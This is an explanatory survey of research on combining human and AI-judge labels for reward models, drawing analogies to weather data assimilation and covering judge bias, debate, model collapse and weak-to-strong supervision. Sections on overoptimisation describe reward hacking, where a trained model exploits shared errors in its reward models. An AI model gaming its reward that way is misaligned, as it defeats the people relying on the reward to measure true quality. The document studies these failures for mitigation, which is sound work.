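Suppose a judge gives the more confident-sounding answer a 70% chance of winning in every pair, while people prefer it in 60% of medical pairs and 80% of coding pairs. If the two kinds are equally common, the judge is perfectly calibrated, because people prefer the confident answer 70% of the time overall. Now suppose the algorithm that selects pairs rates medical ones as more informative, so they make up 80% of the sample. People would prefer the confident answer in 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 80 = 64% of the selected pairs,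 but the judge would still give it a 70% chance. The reward model learns to overvalue a confident tone, although the judge has not changed.

Du and colleagues write the resulting push on the reward as

average over the chosen pairs of (judge's probability − people's probability) × (difference in the answers' features)

Even before selection, calibration doesn't guarantee that this average is zero, because it requires errors to cancel among pairs with the same stated probability, but not among pairs that differ in the same feature, such as tone.

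Their remedy is to estimate the human reward and the judge's deviation from it together. Human votes depend only on the reward, while the judge's votes depend on the reward plus the deviation. The algorithm should then choose pairs that help to separate the two. For a single feature and a single source of deviation, the useful information is

information about the reward − (overlap)² / information about the deviation

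Here the overlap measures how similarly the reward and the deviation would affect the votes. Suppose a developer wants to know how much people value citations, and the judge has an unknown preference for long answers. If the answer with citations is longer in 90 of 100 pairs and shorter in the other 10, the average overlap is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The 100 judge votes are then worth 100 × (1 − 0.8²) = 36. With 50 pairs of each kind, the overlap would be 0 and the votes would be worth the full 100.

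The proposed method, Nuisance-Adjusted Optimal Design (NAOD), picks the pairs with the most information left after this subtraction. It prioritises errors in the reward that would change a trained model's behaviour. Du and colleagues tested it with 17 AI judges on 49,635 archived comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers. Each run used 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 AI labels. Regret measures how far the behaviour implied by the learned reward differs from that implied by a reward fitted to separate human votes.

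| Labels added to the starting model | Regret (thousandths) | Human choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.86 | 57.8% |
| Human labels only | 18.25 | 56.8% |
| Human and AI, entropy-based choice of pairs | 13.42 | 57.1% |
| Human and AI, random pairs | 4.88 | 58.2% |
| Human and AI, most information, ignoring the overlap | 2.81 | 58.2% |
| Human and AI, NAOD | 1.99 | 58.3% |

NAOD reduced regret by 29% compared with the same method without the subtraction, and by 19% compared with the best competing method, which isn't in the table. The entropy rule, a common way to find uncertain cases, did much worse than random selection. But NAOD was barely better than random selection at predicting human choices, and the researchers calculated regret without training a language model, so its practical benefit is unclear.

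NAOD also needs earlier comparisons labeled by both humans and the AI judge to learn how the judge deviates from humans. In a simulation, it did worse than the simpler method when these comparisons were scarce, about as well when there were as many of them as new AI labels, and better when there were twice as many.

### Dividing comparisons between people and AI

Lambert reports that, in later research on AI feedback, the best mix of labels for a broad set of tests came from sending a set of difficult comparisons to people and most of the rest to AI. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a large project in which people instead labelled a trusted set of comparisons, and AI models used that set as a guide for labelling millions more.

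The process began with eight rounds, which produced about a million comparisons. Each round went as follows:

1. Train a reward model on the AI labels and test it on the human ones.
2. For each human-labelled pair, find similar unlabelled pairs. The number is eight if the reward model chose the wrong answer and smaller if it chose the right one, falling to one when it was confident.
3. Have several AI models label the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.
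4. Add the new human and AI labels to their separate sets.

After these rounds, the developers processed tens of millions of existing comparisons without further human labels. They kept a pair if the reward model agreed with its existing label, and otherwise had the AI models judge it again. They also trained a second reward model on the human labels alone and used it as another check.

Experiments on the first round show where the improvement came from. Filtering the data with AI labels alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Filtering it with human labels raised the score by 2.3 points. Putting similar human-labelled examples in the AI's prompt raised the score by 0.9 points over AI labels alone, so human labels can improve AI labels on pairs no person has seen.

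However, the human labellers had help from AI. They saw an AI-written description of what a good answer to each question would need, and they could use search engines and AI assistants, though they had to make the final decision. In a separate test, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. Adding the AI-written descriptions brought it to 72.1, and the full procedure with tools brought it to 74.2. Most of the gain from human labelling therefore depended on the extra information and tools. That is a good reason to provide them, but because some of this help came from AI, a developer can't assume that the human labels' errors are independent of the AI's.

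Label quality mattered more than the amount of data. On an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unfiltered comparisons didn't improve on the initial reward model, but a model trained on a filtered set of about 290,000 beat the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times its size.

### Training under unreliable supervision

In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (2025), Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt studied what happens when both the example answers and the comparisons are unreliable. They used tasks with known answers but had small language models supervise larger ones. For instance, a 2-billion-parameter model wrote solutions to school mathematics problems and compared answers from a 7-billion-parameter model.

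The larger models first learned to imitate the flawed examples and became more accurate than the small models that had written them. The researchers then used the comparisons for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. DPO worked with perfect comparisons, but with unreliable ones it brought little or no improvement and sometimes made the model worse.

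DPO penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, and Ye and colleagues found that no setting of this penalty worked well. A weak penalty let the model overoptimise, meaning that it learned to fit the mistakes in the comparisons. A strong penalty prevented this but kept the model too close to its starting point to unlearn the errors it had copied from the examples.

Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to repair the examples:

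1. Split the examples in half and train a separate model on each half.
2. Have each model write new answers to the questions in the other half, because on its own half it would tend to repeat mistakes it had memorised.
3. Ask the unreliable supervisor to compare each new answer with the old one.
4. Replace up to 15% of the examples with new answers that the supervisor preferred.
5. Train a fresh model on the revised examples, and repeat.

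This worked better than DPO in all four combinations of task and model size, which covered mathematics, database code and safe responses to instructions. A wrong comparison can put at most one bad answer into the training data, and because each model starts afresh, it doesn't inherit the previous model's errors directly. Performance fell when the researchers replaced examples without asking the supervisor, so the comparisons were necessary.

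The study also tested the method with people under time pressure, who had one or two minutes to write an answer and up to a minute to compare two. Label refinement again did better than DPO, but the results most resembled simulations with bad examples and good comparisons, apparently because people in a hurry could still choose the better of two answers fairly easily. The study didn't test training with a separate reward model, so it doesn't show how that would perform with equally bad labels.

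### Using debate to improve a weak judge's labels

A developer can also try to improve the judge's verdicts before using them as rewards. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one strong model solve a problem and defend its answer, and another argue that the answer was right or wrong. A weaker model, the judge, then decided whether to accept the answer. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge saw arguments only from the model that solved the problem.

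The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles with known solutions. The researchers scored judges by averaging their F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that accepted everything would do badly. They also reviewed correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the answer for itself instead of summarising the arguments.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in score from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
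|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less often with a critic present. With only five pairings, it is hard to know whether these conditions matter in themselves or reflect the models' general ability. The first gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the prompt used simpler instructions.

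Where debate helped, judges accepted incorrect answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. This helps training, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for giving it. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so a developer could skip the rebuttals and save money.

In the successful pairings, the judge's score after the debate was within three points of the critic's. This suggests that the judge was mostly adopting the critic's opinion, so a developer who counted the critic's verdict and the judge's later verdict as independent votes would count much of the same evidence twice. Elasky and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the labels and didn't train a model on them, so their results don't show whether the improvement would persist after training.

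### Why errors grow after training

Label errors measured on a language model's outputs before training understate the errors on its outputs after training. Training makes high-scoring outputs more common, and an output can score highly because it is good or because the labels overrate it. By contrast, a weather forecaster can measure an instrument's errors this month and expect similar errors next month, because those errors don't affect the weather.

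Even choosing the best of several answers has this effect. The combined score in the running example has an error variance of 0.8 and is right on average. Suppose a developer generates many answers to one question and keeps the one with the highest combined score. The table shows how far that score exceeds the answer's true quality on average, assuming the errors follow a bell curve and are independent across answers.

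| Answers to choose from | All answers equally good | True quality has a variance of 3 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.7 |

When answers vary in quality, the one the reward model scores highest is usually good, and choosing from more answers still improves true quality. But if all the answers are equally good, the choice depends entirely on the reward model's errors. This may become a bigger problem as training proceeds, because once the model being trained has stopped giving obviously bad answers, the remaining differences in score are more likely to be mistakes.

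The upper limit comes from Afrin and Shihab (2026), who prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that the average overstatement is at most

√(2 × error variance × log K)

for K answers, provided that the scores are right on average before selection and large errors are about as rare as on a bell curve. The logarithm makes the limit grow slowly. Going from 100 answers to 10,000 raises it only from 2.7 to 3.8.

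Averaging several judges lowers the limit but doesn't remove the errors they share. If the errors in numerical scores had an average correlation of 0.39, as in the earlier panel of nine judges, averaging any number of judges could not bring the limit below √0.39, or 62%, of a single judge's. Disagreement between the judges wouldn't reveal the remaining errors, since an answer that exploits a shared mistake gets high scores from all of them.

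Afrin and Shihab tested this on school mathematics problems. They had a small language model write 32 solutions to each problem and used panels of up to five reward models to choose the best. About 37% of the 120 test problems had at least one correct solution among the 32. Choosing by the average of all five reward models gave a correct solution for 10% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single reward model. On average across all possible panels, five reward models chose correctly 2.8 percentage points more often than one and overstated quality less. More elaborate weights, including ones that allowed for correlated errors, didn't lead to significantly better choices than the simple average. Only 3% of the solutions were correct, so the test is weak evidence about stronger models.

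These results concern choosing among finished answers, whereas training also changes which answers the model produces. Ye and colleagues found that in DPO, a weak penalty allowed the model to change more, and unreliable comparisons then made its performance worse. Citing 2023 work by Gao and colleagues, they say performance typically improves at first, then declines as the learned reward diverges from the real goal. Using several reward models delays this decline but doesn't prevent it. According to Afrin and Shihab, Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that some failures remained exploitable in every reward model in an ensemble.

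### Re-estimating the errors during training

If training changes the errors, a developer could measure them again during training. Suppose that, after some training, the judge in the running example overrates the model's new answers by 1.5 points on average, while human scores are still right on average. As with the generous judge discussed earlier, correcting the bias helps much more than changing the weights. If the random errors haven't changed, raising the human's weight from 0.20 to the new best value of 0.45 lowers the mean squared error only from 2.24 to 1.79. Subtracting the judge's new bias and keeping the old weights lowers it to 0.80. With 100 new human scores, the developer could estimate the average gap between the human and the judge with a typical error of about 0.22 points, which is small enough to detect a change of 1.5.

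The human scores have to be new and for answers from the current model. Scores that were used to select those answers or train the model are likely to be too high, for the same reason as the judge's. The check also misses any bias that people share with the judge, and training can make the model exploit that bias without changing the gap. The correction is an average over the current answers, and further training can lead the model to other answers that the corrected score overrates, so the developer would have to keep measuring the gap.

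The available experiments test parts of this idea. Liu and colleagues updated their labels over eight rounds, and the reward model improved as they added filtered data. But they trained only the reward model, so no language model was adapting to its mistakes. Du and colleagues come closest to re-estimating a judge's errors, since their method refits the judge's deviation each time it fits the reward, but they used archived answers that couldn't change in response to the new fit.

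Ye and colleagues collected new comparisons of the current model's answers in every round of DPO, but the comparisons came from the same unreliable supervisor each time, and the model did not improve. It did improve when a perfect evaluator supplied the comparisons. New labels are therefore not enough if they contain the same mistakes as the old ones, and a developer who wants to re-estimate the errors needs some labels that are more trustworthy than those used in training.

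Guaranteeing a result may take a great many trusted measurements. Afrin and Shihab devised a way to use such measurements to certify a limit on overstatement, but with 80 pairs of answers the limit was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful limit would need about 100,000 pairs. Their guarantees hold for a search that adapts to earlier scores only if the errors stay within the assumed limits at every step. They don't cover training in which the model and its errors keep changing together.

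## Repeated training on labels the model helped to make

A trained model often helps to make the training data for its successor, as OpenAI's earlier models did for GPT-6 Astra. Weather forecasters have run a similar loop several times a day for decades. Each analysis, an estimate of the current weather, starts a forecast that becomes the background, or initial estimate, for the next analysis. An error in one round can be mistaken for evidence in the next.

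### When a filter stops responding to observations

A filter that underestimates its own error gives new observations too little weight, which makes it underestimate the next error too. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) uses the term "filter divergence" for the end state, in which the forecasts have gained so much weight that the filter stops responding to observations.

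The earlier example of a developer who tracks a system's average quality weekly shows how serious this problem can be. The weekly drift in true quality has a variance of 0.2, each human observation has an error variance of 4, and the correct gain is 0.2. Suppose the developer wrongly assumes that quality never changes.

| | Gain for the next observation | Stated error variance | Actual error variance |
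|---|---|---|---|
| Correct filter | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| No drift assumed, after 20 weeks | 0.04 | 0.17 | 1.7 |
| No drift assumed, after 100 weeks | 0.01 | 0.04 | 6.9 |

After 100 weeks, the estimate is less accurate than a single new human observation, yet the filter gives that observation a weight of 1%. The stated variance also gets further from the truth every week, unlike in the toy experiment on misjudged variances, where the variances were wrong but fixed.

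The standard remedy is covariance inflation, which *Controlling overestimation of error covariance in ensemble Kalman filters with sparse observations* (2011) credits to Anderson and Anderson in 1999. If the forecaster multiplies the background variance by a factor η above one in every cycle, the gain settles at 1 − 1/η instead of falling to zero. In the example, a factor of 1.25 restores the gain to exactly 0.2, even though the developer knows nothing about the drift. A factor of 2 would give a gain of 0.5, which would make the estimate follow the noise in the human scores and raise its error variance to 1.4.

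Forecasters choose the factor mostly by trial and error. They can also add a fixed amount to the variance. *Ensemble-filtered vortex modeling of strongly disturbed aerodynamic flows* (2020) recommends this for errors in the model itself, while multiplication suits errors from a small ensemble. *Nonlinear stability of the ensemble Kalman filter with adaptive covariance inflation* (2015) proposes extra inflation that switches on only when the filter seems to be malfunctioning and grows as the malfunction gets worse.

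By analogy, a developer who measures a judge's error variance once and reuses it through several rounds of training should at least increase it each round. But this inflation only gives new observations more weight. It doesn't remove bias, which was the main difficulty when researchers let a weather model learn from its own analyses.

### A weather model trained on its own analyses

In an ordinary forecasting loop, the analysis changes each cycle but the model's equations stay the same. Machine learning adds a second loop, because the model can also learn from old analyses. In *Model Training, Data Assimilation, and Forecast Experiments with a Hybrid Atmospheric Model*, Elliott, Arcomano and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of training on analyses produced by an earlier version of the same system.

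They built a hybrid that combines forecasts from SPEEDY, a simple physics-based model of the global atmosphere, with a machine-learning component. They treated ERA5, a widely used reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, as the true weather, and simulated observations by adding random noise to it at about 11% of the model's grid points. They could therefore score forecasts against a known truth, which real forecasters never have.

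The researchers trained the hybrid in three ways, each time on 29 years of data:

- on ERA5 itself, and so on the true states
- on analyses that SPEEDY had helped to make from the noisy observations
- on analyses that the second version of the hybrid had helped to make from the same observations

Each version then supplied the backgrounds for a separate year of analyses. The table shows the change in average analysis error relative to using SPEEDY alone.

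| Quantity | Trained on true states | Trained on SPEEDY's analyses | Retrained on the hybrid's analyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, upper levels | −35.3% | −17.9% | −19.9% |
| Temperature, middle levels | −22.7% | −2.8% | −1.5% |
| Temperature, lowest level | −46.3% | +2.4% | +13.5% |
| Humidity, lowest level | −48.5% | −0.1% | +8.3% |
| Surface pressure | −93% | +0.1% | +0.5% |

High in the atmosphere, the hybrid kept about half of the possible improvement when it learned from imperfect analyses, and retraining added a little more. For temperature at the lowest level, training on the true states had helped a great deal, but training on imperfect analyses made the hybrid slightly worse than the model it was meant to improve, and retraining made it even worse.

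Elliott and colleagues trace most of the damage at the lowest level to the poles, which the hybrid handles crudely, and to ice, where its machine-learning component has difficulty correcting the physics. Retraining amplified these errors, especially the biases. It reduced errors over the southern continents other than Antarctica, where they were more variable. The surface pressure error has a different cause. SPEEDY's mountains are too smooth, which produces an average error of about 17.5 hectopascals. Retraining cannot remove this error because every analysis made with SPEEDY contains it, and so does all of the training data.

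The assimilation scheme assumed that the background had no bias, so a separate bias correction might have done better, as the researchers point out. They did use inflation factors of 1.7 to 1.9, choosing the one that gave the smallest error against the known truth. A real forecaster would have to choose the factor without knowing the truth.

In forecasts one to three days ahead, the two versions that had learned from imperfect analyses made smaller errors than the version that had learned from the truth. This was partly because their forecasts had become smoother, and a smooth forecast avoids the large error that comes from putting a storm in the wrong place. Average forecast error alone would not have revealed the growing bias near the ground or the loss of detail.

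### Which errors a model learns

A model doesn't always copy the mistakes in its training data. In *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature Identified Using GraphCast*, Christensen, Barker and colleagues (2026) set out to study the errors of GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, and found an error in ERA5, the dataset it had learned from. On about 7% of mornings between 2014 and 2016, GraphCast's six-hour forecasts for the Ethiopian Highlands were up to 5°C colder than ERA5, even though its training data included those years.

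The European Centre's physics-based forecasts agreed with GraphCast, and no other temperature field in ERA5 jumped on those days, which suggested that the error was in the reanalysis. The cause was a group of weather stations that often skip their 9 a.m. report and send one at noon. The assimilation scheme compared the noon temperature with the 9 a.m. background and usually rejected the reading because the gap was too large. On some days, though, the gap fell just below the limit of 7.5°C, so the scheme accepted the reading and spread false heat over an area about 1,000 km across. On the days with the largest errors, ERA5's own uncertainty estimate was 0.51°C, barely above the usual 0.45°C, although the typical error was 3°C.

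These jumps affected GraphCast's forecasts only slightly. On normal mornings its forecasts for the region were 0.14°C too warm on average, a warmer bias than in 98.8% of land areas of the same size. This is roughly the bias expected from a model trained to minimise squared error. If 7% of the labels are about 3°C too warm and the model can't predict which days those will be, its best prediction is 0.07 × 3 = 0.21°C too warm every day.

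A second case shows what happens to errors that occur every day. *Bridging short- and medium-range weather forecasting with machine learning* (Smith, Pope and colleagues, 2026) describes Nested-EAGLE, a model from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The model learned from two sets of analyses, a detailed one for the mainland United States and a coarser one for the rest of the world. Near the ground in the United States, the detailed analyses have errors 30–48% smaller than those of the coarser analyses.

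When started from the coarse analysis, Nested-EAGLE removed most of that analysis's extra error within the first six-hour step. It had learned to do this from the better analyses, not by finding the flaws in the worse ones. A sister model trained only on the coarse analyses lost the advantage of a better starting state almost at once and returned to the error level of its training data. Over Europe, where both models had been trained on the same coarse analyses, Nested-EAGLE was no better than the sister model.

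Together with the hybrid's results, these cases suggest that independent random errors average out over many labels, that a rare error the model can't predict leaves a small bias, and that an error that recurs under recognisable conditions, such as over ice, becomes part of what the model learns. By the same logic, if an AI judge added a point to every confident-sounding answer, a reward model trained on its scores would learn that bias, and more labels wouldn't remove it.

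Scoring a model against labels from its own family can hide the problem. Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) found in *HealDA* that some AI weather systems appear to gain about a day of forecast skill when scored against a blurrier reference, usually the system's own analysis. They also warn that ERA5 and the European Centre's operational analysis share data and components, so the difference between them probably understates ERA5's true error. The same would apply to a new judge tested on the old judge's labels.

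### Model collapse

A language model may get no new observations at all. Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to this danger in 2024 with a paper on what happens when each generation of a model learns only from the output of the previous one. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) summarises the simplest version, in which a statistician fits a bell curve to some data, draws a new sample from the fitted curve, fits another curve to that sample and so on. The average drifts and the spread eventually shrinks to nothing, which is known as model collapse.

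The spread shrinks because a finite sample tends to miss rare values. If 1% of people hold a certain view, a sample of 100 labels has a 37% chance of not containing it. A model that learns only from those labels may never produce the view, and then no later generation can recover it. This is a serious loss when the developer wants to know how opinion divides on a question of values, and a measure of agreement with the majority would not detect it.

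The result depends on throwing the original data away. In a reply, also from 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the real data and added each generation's synthetic data to it, and the error stayed bounded. A short calculation shows why. Each new batch makes up a smaller share of the total: half in the second generation, a third in the third and so on. Its random error shrinks by the same factor, so the error variance of an estimated average grows as

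1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

times its starting value. This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, the constant in the title of *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024). When each generation replaces the data, the corresponding sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + … and has no limit. Accumulating data therefore prevents a disaster, but the final estimate is still worse than one from the real data alone.

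Other results sound much more alarming. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), one group proved that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. The group's paper, *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), finds that simply mixing synthetic and real data doesn't solve the problem. If the difference between them doesn't shrink, the best weight for the synthetic data tends towards zero.

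If 0.1% of the labels are a point too high, a simple average of them ends up 0.001 points too high, and more data with the same mixture won't fix that. Progress therefore stops, but this may matter less than it sounds, because few developers would notice an error that small.

Researchers also define collapse differently. For He and colleagues, a model collapses when its long-run error stays large no matter how much data each round contains. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the word when the model ends up worse than it started. The same training loop can meet one definition and not the other.

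### What a fixed share of human labels achieves

He and colleagues study a loop in which every round brings some fresh real data. It fits the running example well. Suppose a model has to learn how good a certain kind of answer is, on the ten-point scale. It starts from 100 human scores, each with an error variance of 4, so its first estimate has an error variance of 4 / 100 = 0.04. In every later round, the developer collects 100 new human scores, and the current model produces 100 synthetic ones that scatter just as widely around its own estimate. The next model gives the human average a weight of w and the synthetic average a weight of 1 − w. Then

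new variance = w² × 0.04 + (1 − w)² × (old variance + 0.04)

The old variance appears in the formula because the synthetic scores repeat the old model's error. Each round carries over a fraction (1 − w)² of that variance. This fraction is less than 1 for any positive w, so old errors fade and the total variance converges to a limit.

| Weight of the fresh human labels | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | Limit |
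|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 4.04 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| 0.618 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

Even a weight of 0.1 keeps the error bounded, though at more than four times its starting value. This loop has collapsed by Yi and colleagues' definition but not by He and colleagues', since larger batches would reduce the error.

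The best weight when the batches are equal is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, which is 1 divided by the golden ratio. With k human labels for every synthetic one, it is

w = (√(k² + 4k) − k) / 2

He and colleagues derive the same formula for several kinds of statistical model. At the best weight, the long-run error variance is also w times the variance from the fresh human labels alone. The next table compares this with pooling all the labels and treating them alike, as a developer might do after losing track of which ones are synthetic.

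| Synthetic labels per human label | Best weight for the human labels | Error variance relative to human labels alone, best weight | The same, all labels pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Pooling does little harm when the batches are equal in size but a lot when synthetic labels dominate. This is another reason to record where each label came from. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that researchers have proposed watermarks so that developers can identify synthetic material in text they find online.

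Synthetic labels add no new information, but they help here because they preserve some from earlier human labels, which the method assumes are no longer available. A developer who kept every human label would have 1,100 after ten rounds, and an error variance of 4 / 1,100 ≈ 0.004 instead of 0.025. The golden ratio is therefore a good rule only for someone who can't keep or reuse old data, for example for privacy reasons.

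The calculation also assumes that the synthetic scores are unbiased around the current estimate. That is doubtful when each round also trains the model against a reward, since over-optimisation pushes errors in one direction. Suppose every round adds 0.1 points to the synthetic scores of confident-sounding answers. The same kind of recursion gives

long-run bias = bias of the human labels + 0.1 × (1 − w) / w

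With a weight of 0.1 on human labels, the second term is 0.9 points, which does far more harm than the random error. With a weight of 0.618 it is 0.06 points, and with no human labels it grows without limit. This extension isn't in He and colleagues' work, but it matches what Eyre found for weather, where a model's bias survived in full when there were no anchors. Any drift is a reason to give human labels more than the golden-ratio weight of 0.618. No choice of w reduces the first term, which is the bias of the people who provide the labels.

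Text is harder to model than a single score because a model has to get the probabilities of many possible outputs right. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, criticise earlier guarantees for using straight-line distance. By that measure, two distributions over 10,000 outcomes can be only 0.02 apart even if they share no outcomes. Their own guarantee, which uses a more suitable distance, needs a higher ratio of human to synthetic data.

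That ratio is enough to prevent collapse, but it can be far higher than necessary. For ten equally common outcomes and a model that samples from its learned probabilities without adjusting them, the theorem requires more than 200 human items per synthetic one. Under the paper's equations, however, the same model returns to the human distribution with any positive share of human data, as long as training is exact. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) also concludes that enough real data in every generation prevents collapse, and that staying very close to the first model takes far more real data than synthetic. None of these results gives a percentage that a developer could apply to a real language model.

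### Checking synthetic labels before using them

Most developers filter synthetic data before training on it. Yi and colleagues study the effect of doing this over many rounds with an imperfect verifier, which may be a person or another model. In their main analysis, a model generates data, the verifier accepts or rejects each item, and the next model trains on the accepted items. They prove for a simple regression that filtering can prevent collapse, and that the model moves steadily towards the answer the verifier's checks are centred on, which they call the verifier's "knowledge center".

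Suppose the model's scores for some kind of answer start 2 points too low, the verifier's checks are centred 1 point too high, and each round halves the distance between the two. Ignoring random error, the model's scores will be off by

−2, −0.5, +0.25, +0.63, +0.81, …

and will approach +1. The first two rounds are a great success. Every later round makes the model worse, although it agrees with the verifier more and more. A stricter verifier gets the model to the same place sooner. The developer would need some trusted labels to know when to stop.

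Yi and colleagues trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it 40 times, each time keeping the 10% of its images that a verifier rated most realistic. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the generator's error score fell to 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000. With weaker verifiers, the generator stopped improving early or got worse, and without a verifier it deteriorated badly. A small language model trained to summarise news also improved for several rounds and then levelled off. That test filtered summaries by comparing them with reference answers, which a developer without ground truth wouldn't have.

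A perfect verifier can still be too strict. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies a verifier that measures each generated answer's error exactly and accepts the answer if the error is below a threshold. A tighter threshold leaves fewer examples to learn from, so when training updates only some of the model's parameters, as is often done to save money, tightening the threshold can first lower the final error and then raise it.

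They also find that some randomness in the generated answers helps. If a model always gives nearly the same answer to a question, the verifier mainly accepts answers to questions the model already gets right, and the next model learns little. If the answers vary, the verifier can pick out the ones that happen to correct the model's error. When training updates every parameter, enough examples survive, and the threshold is already small compared with this variation, halving the threshold cuts the inherited part of the squared error to about a sixteenth. The original error then shrinks by a constant factor each round.

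This agrees with the Skywork experiments, in which filtering with human labels helped far more than filtering with AI labels alone. A filter adds the verifier's knowledge, so a verifier that shares the model's mistakes adds little.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels often outperforms the weaker model, which offers some hope that a model can do better than its labels. Burns and colleagues introduced this idea, called weak-to-strong generalization, in 2023 as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. In the early experiments, though, the strong model did worse than it would have with correct labels.

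In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) nearly close that gap on several tasks by choosing which weak labels to use. They train a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether its answer is right, then keep only the labels with the highest predicted chance of being right. The table shows three students' accuracy on multiple-choice questions, averaged over five benchmarks. The OLMo teacher answered 43.1% of the questions correctly, and the Qwen teacher 52.6%.

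| Labels used for training | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 77.3% | 79.4% |
| Weak labels, chosen at random | 74.7% | 83.8% | 86.0% |
| Weak labels on which two teachers agree | 76.7% | 82.9% | 85.1% |
| Weak labels with the highest trust scores | 80.9% | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% | 85.2% | 87.0% |

All three students were far more accurate than their teachers before any training, so they are unlikely to have learned many new facts from them. More likely, training taught them to use what they already knew. For the two Qwen students, choosing labels on which two weak teachers agreed worked worse than choosing labels at random, which is another case where agreement was a poor guide to accuracy.

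Uzunoğlu and colleagues also let each trained student become the next teacher, and the gains grew from one generation to the next. But this loop still relied on known answers, because the trust network was trained on questions with known answers from a different benchmark. The network worked well on new questions in the same format but got worse when the format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. For a task that nobody can check, a developer would have to train the network on easier questions and hope that the teacher's activations indicate errors in the same way on the hard ones.

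*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) explains mathematically when a student can outperform its supervisors. A student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations. The student's error is 6 when the supervisors' largest errors follow a pattern it can learn, and 3 when they don't.

As a result, inverse-variance weights, which are best for combining scores, may be wrong for combining training labels. In the running example, the human's error variance is 4 and the judge's is 1. Suppose the human's errors are all random, while 0.2 of the judge's variance comes from a preference for long answers. Suppose also that the student in effect averages 100 similar labels, which divides the random part of the variance by 100 but leaves the part due to length preference unchanged.

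| | Error variance of one label | What the student inherits |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4 | 4 / 100 = 0.04 |
| Judge | 1 | 0.8 / 100 + 0.2 = 0.208 |

The human should get a weight of 0.2 for a single answer. Applying the same formula to the right-hand column gives a training weight of 0.208 / (0.04 + 0.208) = 0.84. Using 0.2 in training would make the student's error variance about four times as large. The figures are invented, and people have systematic preferences too, but the example shows how a noisy human label can deserve more weight in training than its accuracy suggests.

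The developer can't find these weights from unlabelled data. Li and Cai construct two situations in which two supervisors give exactly the same labels but the truth differs. The first supervisor should get five-eighths of the weight in one situation and three-eighths in the other. Disagreement between supervisors doesn't reveal the error they have in common. The developer therefore needs clean labels to choose the weights, but the number needed depends on how many differences between the supervisors remain unresolved, not on the size of the student. There are always fewer unresolved differences than supervisors.
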